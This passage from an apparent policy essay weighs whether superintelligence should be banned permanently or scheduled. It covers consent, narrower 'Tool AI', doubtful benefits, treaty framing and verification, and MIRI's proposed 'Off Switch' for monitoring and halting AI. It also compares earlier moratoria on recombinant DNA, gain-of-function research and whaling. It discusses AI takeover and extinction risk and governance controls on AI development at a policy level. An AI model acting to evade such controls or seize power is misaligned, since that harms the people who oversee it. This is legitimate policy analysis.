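Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made a milder version of this case in an interview recorded in July 2026. He said that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which he compared to the death toll of the Second World War. He does not think Silicon Valley, or even the West, should make the decision before most of the world has seriously considered it.

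One objection is that people impose risks on each other all the time. If everyone at risk had to agree first, nobody could fly an aeroplane over a town. A supporter of the argument can answer that the risk from aeroplanes is tiny, and that the people below can vote for stricter rules.

It is harder to answer someone who is dying and would accept the gamble. That person has not consented to a ban. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which seems to favour the ban. But a government that enforced it would do more than fail to save the patient, because it would stop other people who were trying to help.

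Ord thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. A majority could come to want it later, however governments measured consent, so his version of the consent argument supports a ban only until then. A stricter version that requires everyone's consent supports never building it, but would also forbid a great many things that almost nobody objects to.

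### Narrower AI

Aguirre mainly argues that much less dangerous AI could provide most of what people want from superintelligence, and that the rest is not worth the extra danger, so people should build the less dangerous kind. He first made this case in the essay *Close the Gates*, which he later developed into *Keep the Future Human*.

In his account, the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He calls AI that doesn't combine all three "Tool AI". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but narrow. Google DeepMind trained it with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, a general model from 2023. Developers could also link narrow systems of superhuman ability to a general one of roughly human ability. The parts would communicate in language that people can read, and the most general parts would not run much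 faster than people think.

Aguirre would keep companies from going further by capping the compute they may use to train and run AI. He would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that score high on all three properties, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful.

He goes through the reasons people give for wanting stronger AI. Cures for disease, slower ageing and clean energy would be largely good, and he thinks people could reach many of these goals with weaker AI, though more slowly. Nanotechnology and genetic engineering could do as much harm as good if they arrived suddenly. Superhuman "advice" and "coordination" would in practice mean machines telling people what to do. He suspects that many of the companies and governments in the race really want power.

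The weak point in the case for not building superintelligence is that weaker AI would deliver benefits more slowly. Suppose superintelligence would produce treatments ten years sooner, and that these would prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths a year. Waiting for weaker AI to find them would then lead to about 62 million additional deaths, fewer than the 80 million expected deaths from a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If the treatments prevented half of all deaths, waiting would lead to about 310 million additional deaths, as many as expected from an extinction risk of nearly 4 per cent. These figures leave out future generations.

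Slower economic growth would also keep people poor for longer. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that AI of GPT-4's generation was enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". This was one economist's guess, but if he was right, stopping short of superintelligence would slow growth less than supporters of superintelligence fear.

Tool AI might also be hard to keep as a tool. A business that pays someone to check every step has a financial reason to remove that person. A collection of tools can also be more general and capable than any of its parts, as Aguirre acknowledges, so inspectors would need to judge whole networks of systems as well as single models.

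These arguments don't rule out ever building superintelligence. Aguirre writes that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, after it has learned how to do so safely. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online edition of Keep the Future Human, he describes choosing not to replace humanity with machines, "at least for a while!" He argues that waiting lets almost everyone enjoy the benefits later. People who die before then would miss them, and there could be many such people.

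### Are the benefits real?

Tanya de Villiers-Botha, who chairs the philosophy department at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, doubts that superintelligence would bring these benefits at all. Some enthusiasts would accept more climate damage now, from the energy that data centres use, in the hope that superintelligence will later repair the climate. De Villiers-Botha (2025), in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, replies roughly as follows:

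1. People should take a grave risk for the sake of a benefit only if they have good evidence that they will get it.
2. Nobody has good evidence that superintelligence will arrive in time, or that it would solve problems such as climate change.
3. So nobody should take grave risks to build it.

She rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are good at different things, and an ability that helps one animal might only waste another's energy. A machine with every possible ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its answers could come too late. A more limited machine might lack the abilities the problem required.

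Events have weakened part of de Villiers-Botha's case. She saw no good reason to assume that AI's fluency with language would turn into scientific creativity, and a year later a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Her point about politics has held up better. Climate change and poverty are hard to solve partly because so many people would have to act against their short-term interests, and a cleverer plan does not make them willing. But some inventions need little cooperation. People would buy a cheap source of clean energy without caring about the climate, and de Villiers-Botha accepts that superintelligence might find an invention like this.

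Her conclusion is also narrower than a ban, because it counts against gambling the climate on superintelligence but not against a slow project that uses little energy and carries little risk.

### "Never" or "not until"

A solution to alignment would answer some of these objections and leave others standing.

| Argument | If researchers solved alignment | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can show that people could control it | Mostly answered, if they could also prove that the solution worked | "Never" if control is impossible in principle, otherwise "not until" |
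| Even an obedient one would leave people without power or purpose | Survives | "Never" if no institutions could keep people in charge, otherwise "not until" |
| Nobody may impose the risk without consent | Weaker, because the risk would be smaller | "Never" if everyone must agree, "not until" if a majority is enough |
| Narrower AI offers most of the benefits | Weaker, because going further would be less dangerous | "Not until" |
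| The benefits are doubtful | Survives, but there would be less risk for the benefits to justify | "Not until" |

People who think control is impossible in principle would reject the heading of the middle column. They would say that researchers could never make a superintelligence controllable, even if they might make it kind. Such a machine would still take power away from people, so this position is close to the argument about power and purpose.

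That argument is the best basis for a permanent ban, because better engineering does not resolve it. But it requires a pessimistic view of institutions. Someone who thinks people could learn to keep an obedient superintelligence in a subordinate role, perhaps after a century of practice with weaker AI, should want a very long ban that can be lifted.

### Talk of inevitability

Many people never consider these arguments because they think somebody will build superintelligence anyway. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this belief has a political effect. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he writes that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

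He describes how such a prediction could become self-fulfilling. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies that have the money, and governments avoid regulating their own leading AI companies. Other kinds of AI then get less money and attention. He thinks even people who call "alignment" the central problem are assuming that somebody will build superhuman AI and that the difficulty is technical. In the closing chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre likewise rejects the claims that people must build superintelligence or cannot stop it.

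O'Sullivan is right that superintelligence will arrive only if people fund and build it, but that doesn't mean any one of them could prevent it. If ten companies are racing and one stops, the other nine will carry on, so an executive at any of the ten can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. But governments acting together could stop all ten, so they have a much weaker excuse for calling superintelligence inevitable.

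He is an awkward ally for the campaigners, though. He thinks that talk of AI destroying humanity helps the companies too, by making them look indispensable and drawing attention away from warehouse workers already managed by software. He would support international limits on the most dangerous AI research, but as part of giving the public more say over technology in general.

### Could a ban last?

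Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible and that the United States and China could eventually agree to one. Today people have to extrapolate to see the danger, but he expects that as AI improves, leaders will see it in the systems they already have and act to protect their own families and countries.

He also thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments could do something similar by destroying equal amounts of computing capacity.

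Ord's optimism depends on AI improving gradually. He thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen, and his median estimate for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. If capabilities jumped in a few months, leaders might see the danger too late to negotiate.

The better chips and algorithms that Miotti warns about would pose a harder problem for a permanent ban. Suppose it would cost $10 billion to train a superintelligence today, and such improvements halved the cost every year. It would cost about $10 million in ten years and less than $10,000 in twenty. Inspectors would at first have to watch only a few companies and governments, but after twenty years they would have to watch everyone who could afford to spend $10,000. Few people would want to live under a government capable of that much surveillance.

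The halving is invented, and it would continue only if people kept paying for research and factories. Ord suggests that governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, and that a lasting ban would discourage speculative investment and become easier to keep as people got used to it. He also puts a lot of weight on morality. He thinks researchers avoid cloning human beings mainly because they believe it is wrong, not because inspectors watch every laboratory. But nearly everyone would have to accept such a norm, since a single group that ignored it might be able to build a superintelligence.

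He acknowledges that a ban could backfire by provoking a backlash or by leaving many developers just below the limit, ready to race. He also does not want a ban to be irreversible. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would need a compelling reason to resume it.

A permanent ban would also give up any protection that superintelligence could offer against other dangers, such as the pandemics and nuclear wars that worry Lifland. If those dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year (another invented figure), it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Supporters of "never" therefore have to believe that people with weaker AI could reduce these dangers nearly as well, or that superintelligence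 would not reduce them. De Villiers-Botha's point about cooperation supports their case on nuclear war, since governments do not need superintelligence to know that they should avoid it. The point applies less to a new disease, which may require a vaccine that nobody has developed.

### Is it too far away to matter?

Some sceptics think superintelligence is too distant or too uncertain to need a schedule or a ban. O'Sullivan notes that since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* finds little proof, beyond speculation, of how large the leap from today's AI to AGI must be. De Villiers-Botha sees no reason to be confident that superintelligence is even possible.

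Past forecasts deserve this scepticism, but the AI of late 2026 is much stronger evidence than those forecasters had. Ord thinks the most dangerous kind of AI is probably more than a decade away, but he still wants governments to prepare for it to come soon. He compares them to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them.

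The sceptics have a better case against caps on chips and training runs than against a law that forbids only superintelligence. If nobody can build superintelligence for a century, that law would do almost no harm in the meantime, but the caps would immediately hold back useful AI and give governments new powers over the companies that make it.

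## What does each framing concede before negotiations begin?

Governments that meet to set a date for superintelligence have already conceded that it may arrive. Arguments against ever building it can influence the treaty only if someone raises them at the talks, and a delegate who objects to every date will seem to be obstructing the meeting. Governments that meet to write a permanent ban have already set aside the option of a long delay in exchange for a share of the benefits, and a delegate who would accept that trade will be in a similarly awkward position.

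### Agendas, focal points and first offers

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who won public disputes. They argued that a group also exercises power when it limits discussion to questions that cannot hurt it. One of their examples is a professor who plans to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal, so the minutes would show no conflict.

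The theory is hard to test, because every agenda leaves something out and silence can also mean that people are content. Bachrach and Baratz suggested starting with who gains and who loses from the usual way of doing things. Companies that want to build superintelligence gain from a debate confined to timing. But the public debate in 2026 still includes whether to build it at all, and legislators in London and Washington have proposed outright bans. That question is more likely to be left out when a small group of American and Chinese officials drafts the text.

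Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why some proposals attract agreement whatever their merits. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to divide $100 into two piles in the same way as an unseen partner, 36 of 41 divided it equally. If many agreements are possible and everyone would rather agree than fail, people tend to settle on one that stands out, called a focal point.

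In Schelling's example of limits in war, "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas both sides understand "no gas" without discussing it. A flat ban on superintelligence and a round year such as 2040 have some of the same simplicity, while a cap of 10²⁴ operations needs much more explanation. But the ban would be less clear than it sounds, because soldiers can recognise gas but people do not agree on what counts as superintelligence.

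He also pointed out that negotiators can gain by losing the freedom to back down. A president who has promised voters never to allow superintelligence can truthfully tell China that a compromise would do serious political damage at home. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, they cannot reach a deal.

Psychologists have measured how much an opening number influences later ones, an effect they call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

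Anchoring affects experts too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, showed estate agents the same house with different asking prices. Raising the asking price by $18,000 raised the agents' average valuation by about $7,400, or 41 per cent of the increase.

In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler ran three experiments in which people played buyers and sellers. Whoever made the first offer tended to get the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other person concentrated on their own target or on how badly the person who made the offer needed a deal. In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie pooled negotiation studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the result, which means that opening figures accounted for roughly a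 quarter of the variation in outcomes.

These experiments might help us understand a negotiation over whether superintelligence should arrive in 2035 or 2060. They are much less useful for understanding a choice between 2040 and "never", because a party that says "never" rejects superintelligence itself, whatever the date.

There is little evidence that framing has effects like these in real treaty talks. Governments negotiate each treaty only once, so nobody can compare the result with what a different opening would have produced. Their delegates prepare for months, know their own targets and need approval from home, all of which should weaken an anchor. Rodriguez and Cox also report that Kokotajlo expects a deal to look more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union than a treaty signing, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Officials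 who talk every day can reopen the original question if their governments let them.

One survey is more relevant, although it questioned pedestrians rather than diplomats. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Ninety per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States when told it came from President Reagan, but only 44 per cent did when told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

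Who proposes a framing may matter as much as the framing itself. When the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media accused Amodei of Cold War tactics, according to Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI and intensified fears over its future* (2026). A Chinese official might dismiss a date, a condition or a ban proposed by an American company for the same reason.

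### What "when" concedes

In July 2026, Axios wrote that Plan A's authors think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. If that were true, only timing would be left to discuss. But none of their remarks that Axios quoted goes that far. In the introduction to the scenario, the AI Futures Project forecasts that companies will "probably succeed" in building smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years.

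Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan S, a complete halt, was one of two possible deals with China that the group chose to highlight. Mowshowitz says the group doesn't recommend it because it would be unstable and hard to get others to accept. So they think a halt would probably fail. That is a weaker claim than Axios's, and governments could try to prove it wrong.

A short summary of Plan A will probably reach more people than the full text. Mowshowitz expects most people who come across the plan to reduce it to a few sentences without ever reading it. Kokotajlo told Semafor's *View* that the group was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing". He hoped that others would write something more compelling. It is reasonable for a think tank to leave persuasion to others, but an official who briefs a president may know only the summary.

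The "when" framing's most basic concession is that building superintelligence is legitimate. Plan A calls for companies in several countries to scale "slowly and safely together towards superintelligence". A government that signed a treaty with this purpose would have accepted the companies' goal. This could have legal effects, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in the light of its object and purpose. If a clause about a new training method were ambiguous, a government that wanted to allow the method could argue that the treaty's whole purpose was to reach superintelligence safely.

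Setting a date also shifts the burden of proof from the builders, who would bear it under a rule of "not until it is shown safe", to anyone who wants more time. If the rule is "not before 2040", people who want a longer delay in 2039 have to make the case for it. Whichever side bears the burden will often lose, because nobody can be certain before building a superintelligence whether it would be safe.

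The government that needs the other's agreement may also have to pay for it. Suppose that in 2039 one government thinks building would be worth $10 trillion to it, while another expects to suffer $15 trillion of harm. If the treaty permits building in 2040, the second government would pay up to $15 trillion for an extension, and the first would accept anything over $10 trillion. If they split the difference, the payment is $12.5 trillion. If the treaty instead forbids building without both governments' consent, the first government cannot offer enough to buy that consent, so neither pays. Superintelligence stays unbuilt in both cases, but the government that wanted to build receives $12.5 trillion only under the treaty that set a date.

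In practice the extension might require larger concessions than this, because people dislike giving up what they regard as theirs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave mugs to some students and let them trade with others. The owners typically wanted about twice as much for a mug as the other students would pay. The experiment didn't test governments or companies, but a company that had waited thirteen years for a promised date would surely describe an extension as a broken promise.

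A permitted date also keeps investors interested. O'Sullivan thinks a forecast arrival of human-level AI in 5 to 20 years is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. In 2026, a target of 2040 falls inside that range. The comparison is a little unfair, because Plan A would bring inspectors and published research long before 2040.

If negotiations begin with when to build superintelligence, states that oppose building it at all lose the most obvious occasion to say so. It would be strange for two governments to decide alone whether anyone should build it, since a failed superintelligence could kill people everywhere, but choosing a year looks more like a technical matter for the countries that have the laboratories. In Alexander's description of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would eventually bring in other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting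 observers", who would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits. He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

Framing the decision as one about timing makes a narrow vote easier to defend, but it doesn't determine who votes. A worldwide vote on timing is possible, and two governments could decide whether to build superintelligence without asking anyone else.

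All of these concessions are avoidable. Plan A's rules concede less than its title does, because they set no binding date. Negotiators who start with "when" can also change the subject, as Soares hopes they would if Plan A produced frightening evidence. But they will probably start with whatever detailed plan is available. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in a crisis and follows plans already prepared, and says the group published Plan A with that in mind.

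In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and he wants people to write such scenarios. Supporters of a halt would do well to write one, although they already have a full draft treaty from MIRI, which Plan A lacks.

### What "never" concedes

The United States and China, the two most important governments, might never join negotiations over a permanent ban. Both want the wealth and military power that AI could bring, and a ban would offer them only safety in return, which a government that doubts the danger would not see as a gain. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that had such weapons took part in the negotiations. A similar ban on superintelligence would bind almost every country except those able to build it.

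Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that no country would refuse a ban if its leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them too. They accept that a reckless leader might go ahead if he saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are wildly wrong. In that case, they say, a coalition of worried powers could threaten to use force. But their example coalition includes both the United States and China, so it shows how the two could restrain a third country but not how to persuade either of them to join if its leaders believed those odds.

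China might also object to stopping while it is behind. Yishan, a commenter whom Mowshowitz discusses, thinks Beijing would plausibly accept equality with the United States in AI but reject a deal that enshrined American superiority. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months. Under Plan A, Chinese companies could catch up, whereas a permanent halt might preserve the lead. A ban could reduce this problem by setting its limits below what both countries can already do, as MIRI's draft does for new training runs, but then the United States would have more to give up.

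Proposing "never" also gives up a bargaining chip, since nobody can promise a share of the wealth from a superintelligence that will never be built. Mowshowitz says he would be completely happy to trade away half the "lightcone", meaning everything in the universe that humanity could ever reach. A prize that large ought to allow terms that leave everyone better off.

Schelling's work on commitment suggests that a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence may be a weaker bargaining chip than it looks. The promise has to hold after superintelligence exists, when the country that controls it may no longer need anyone's goodwill. A cautious government would value a promised half of the benefits at much less than half, unless it had some way to enforce the promise. Plan A tries to make the promise enforceable by first spreading advanced AI across several countries.

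Supporters of a ban can still offer to share AI that falls well short of superintelligence, and can do so immediately. Semafor's article argues that present capabilities alone could drive years of innovation and economic growth, given enough data centres. Access to today's AI may appeal more than a share of a galaxy to a government that wants better hospitals before the next election.

"Never" also has a credibility problem, because many people who campaign for a ban do not mean it. In the same online answer, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if people could buy 80 years before superintelligence, "that might well be enough". A Chinese negotiator who read this, along with MIRI's hopes for superintelligence "when eventually developed", could reasonably conclude that "never" was an opening bid.

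The anchoring experiments suggest that an extreme opening bid can help the bidder, but *Starting High and Ending with Nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) found that extreme first offers offended recipients and led some to walk away. A campaigner who privately wants "not until it is safe" therefore takes a risk by demanding "never", and could also lose the trust of allies who sincerely support a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar have less of a problem because they seem to mean "permanently" literally.

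### Controls first or prohibition first

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument about the order of steps. On 14 June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect other nuclear activities and report violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

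Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing stocks within three months after it took effect. They would work out a system of control afterwards.

Each side had chosen the order that protected it if the talks later stalled. If they stalled halfway through Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would by then have destroyed its bombs, with no reliable way to discover whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, and they may have disagreed less about that goal than about who should bear the risk while pursuing it.

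On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority mattered little because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps does not explain all of this. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and was unlikely to abandon it while the Americans had a monopoly. Soviet leaders expected Western countries to outvote them on the new authority, and they objected to losing the veto. They also did not want foreigners owning mines or inspecting factories in their closed society. The United States set no date for giving up its bombs, and it tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 July, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech. The wartime alliance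 that Kokotajlo offers as a model had lasted only until the common enemy was defeated.

The best evidence that the order was not decisive comes from 1948, when the Soviet Union proposed that prohibition and control take effect at the same time. This removed the original disagreement about which came first, but the two sides still reached no deal, largely because Western governments thought the inspections Moscow would accept were far too weak.

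Negotiations over superintelligence would be easier in one respect because nobody has built it, so neither side would have to destroy one while the other kept its options open. But the United States has more chips and better models, so the old problem of unequal concessions could return. China could fear that it would face inspections immediately but never reach equality, and the United States could fear giving up its lead to a rival that was cheating.

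### A ban with a way out

A conditional prohibition avoids some of the concessions made by both scheduling and prevention. It leaves the burden of proof with the builders and sets no year for investors to wait for. Governments can still negotiate how they would share the benefits if somebody met the condition. But it concedes that building superintelligence might one day be legitimate, which is too much for someone like Johnnie Moore, who considers the project immoral.

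A prohibition also gives a lot of power to any government that can refuse to lift it. Suppose scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe, and building it would be worth $10 trillion to each of two governments. Either could withhold its consent until the other made a concession on trade or Taiwan. Under a fixed date, a wary government would instead have to make concessions to get an extension. It makes sense to prefer the blackmail that happens under a prohibition, because a delay is much easier to reverse than a disaster, but a president might not want to defend to voters an agreement that lets Beijing block a cure for cancer.

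Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests a deal for people who disagree about how fast AI is moving. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he proposes that they choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extreme pandemic, and agree to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Both sides could accept, because sceptics expect that the signs won't appear and worriers expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed. The signs could also come too late, since an intelligence explosion might be under way before unemployment reached even 10 per cent.

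### Building the brake first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes that governments build the ability to halt AI development before they agree on whether to use it. This ability, which the team calls an "Off Switch", would consist of the technical equipment, laws and institutions that governments need to monitor the most capable AI and restrict it on demand. The halt would come later, if there were enough political will, and would last until the field had good reason to think development could resume without catastrophe.

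The team favours an eventual halt but thinks people who don't could still want the switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and other threats to national security. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defines a similar goal in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He calls it "capability restraint", meaning people's ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Someone can want that ability without having decided where development should stop.

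If governments had a working switch, "nobody can stop this" would also no longer be a reason to discuss only when superintelligence should arrive. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who reports that some people who build AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

But development continues until somebody uses the switch, so the proposal in effect concedes that companies can keep going now in exchange for a better chance of stopping them later. It could even speed them up, if having the switch made governments feel safe enough to allow more than they otherwise would. MIRI's team itself describes the switch and the halt together as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and it rates the risk of the world getting stuck with bad institutions or values as medium.

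The proposal also puts controls before prohibition, as Baruch did. China would have to admit inspectors while American companies were still ahead and still building, with no guarantee that anyone would press the switch. China could object much as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The team seems aware that some countries will need an incentive, since its list of about 400 research questions includes how benefit-sharing might help countries move to such an agreement.

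Much would depend on who could press the switch. If both governments had to press it, development would continue whenever they disagreed. If either could press it alone, a disagreement would stop development, but each government would be giving its rival the power to shut down one of its most valuable industries. Engineers might design chips that ran large training jobs only while both governments kept renewing a licence, so that development would stop if either did nothing. Washington and Beijing would have to choose between these designs before they could finish building the switch. That choice would determine what happens when they disagree, which is much of what the proposal lets them postpone.

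## What became of earlier moratoria that were meant to be reviewed?

Some people object that a pause on superintelligence would merely postpone the danger, because companies would start again as soon as it ended. Others, including Bostrom, fear that it would never end. Scientists and governments have tried similar bans on other activities since the 1970s. In some cases the ban ended and the activity resumed, and in others the ban has never ended.

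### Two pauses that ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria with new kinds of antibiotic resistance, or with genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Their letter in *Science* asked for the pause to last "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated", or until researchers knew how to stop the molecules from spreading, and it set no end date. Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have respected it.

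The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years.

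This pause only postponed the research, as Berg intended. But scientists used the time to develop safeguards, such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. It is hard to say how much harm this prevented, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda, so the meeting decided how the research should proceed with little discussion of whether it should.

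The second pause began on 17 October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make the viruses behind influenza and the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS more deadly or more contagious. The freeze was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, so it would have continued if officials had done nothing. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue.

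The NIH lifted the freeze on 19 December 2017, after its parent department set up a review procedure for risky proposals. By early 2019 reviewers had approved two bird-flu projects of the kind that had caused the alarm. The freeze had no end date but lasted a little over three years, largely because the government that imposed it could lift it without anyone else's agreement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this type, again until officials had written a new policy.

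### The whaling review

Whaling provides the best evidence that a conditional ban can go on indefinitely. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) contains the ban and a promise to keep it under review "based upon the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects and consider other limits. The ban is still in force in late 2026, and NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a US government page, still calls it temporary.

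The International Whaling Commission passed its whaling ban by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995). That was one vote more than the required three-quarters of votes cast. The review made little difference because the Commission had to reassess the ban but did not have to approve it again, so ending it would also take three-quarters of the votes, according to a footnote in the same article. When nobody has that majority, officials just put new dates on the tables of zero catch limits, as they did in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998).

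Many governments said they wanted the whaling moratorium to be temporary, and *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements. Britain said in 1981 that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain's delegate in 1982 spoke of "just a temporary interruption". Morishita has represented Japan at the International Whaling Commission and is making Japan's case, so the selection is one-sided. But the quotations suggest that governments with different aims voted for the same text, much as people with different aims signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

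In 1992 the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee finished a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely kill, and in 1993 it unanimously recommended that the Commission adopt it. When the Commission declined, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that the Commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science". In 1994 the Commission accepted the method but wanted rules on inspection before anyone used it. Negotiators met more than 40 times over those rules, and the talks broke down in 2005.

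Morishita complains that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents added another. That may be true, but the opponents had good reason to care about inspection. Soviet fleets had concealed the killing of about 180,000 whales, and under the Commission's rules, each government appointed the inspectors on its own factory ships. Britain's fisheries minister, John Gummer, said the burden of proof "must rest with those who say they want to continue with whaling" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

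In June 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a vote, by 33 to 32 with one abstention, on a declaration that the ban was meant to be temporary (IISD (2006)) and was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect. Lifting the ban would have taken the votes of 53 of the Commission's 70 members, according to *Report 83* of the Australian Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties.

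Twenty years later the position is much the same. In October 2026 a resolution that could have opened the way to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the Commission's meeting, as Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. The three-quarters rule also blocked opponents of whaling at that meeting, where a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

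The ban lasted, but it never stopped all commercial whaling. A government that objects in time to a decision of the International Whaling Commission is not bound by it, and Norway has never withdrawn its objection. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it resume whaling. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, then used an exemption for scientific research. The Commission's *Total catches* lists 1,941 whales killed by Japan in the Antarctic under its objection in 1986/87, 273 under the research exemption the next season, and 866 in 2005/06. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

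According to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group EIA, the three countries have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986. Even so, the worldwide catch fell by 82 per cent, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, based on figures in Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

Whaling has declined partly because tastes changed. Japan consumed around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and consumes about 5,000 now, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because demand was weak, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Iceland's government now plans a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling there.

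### Antarctica and the year 2048

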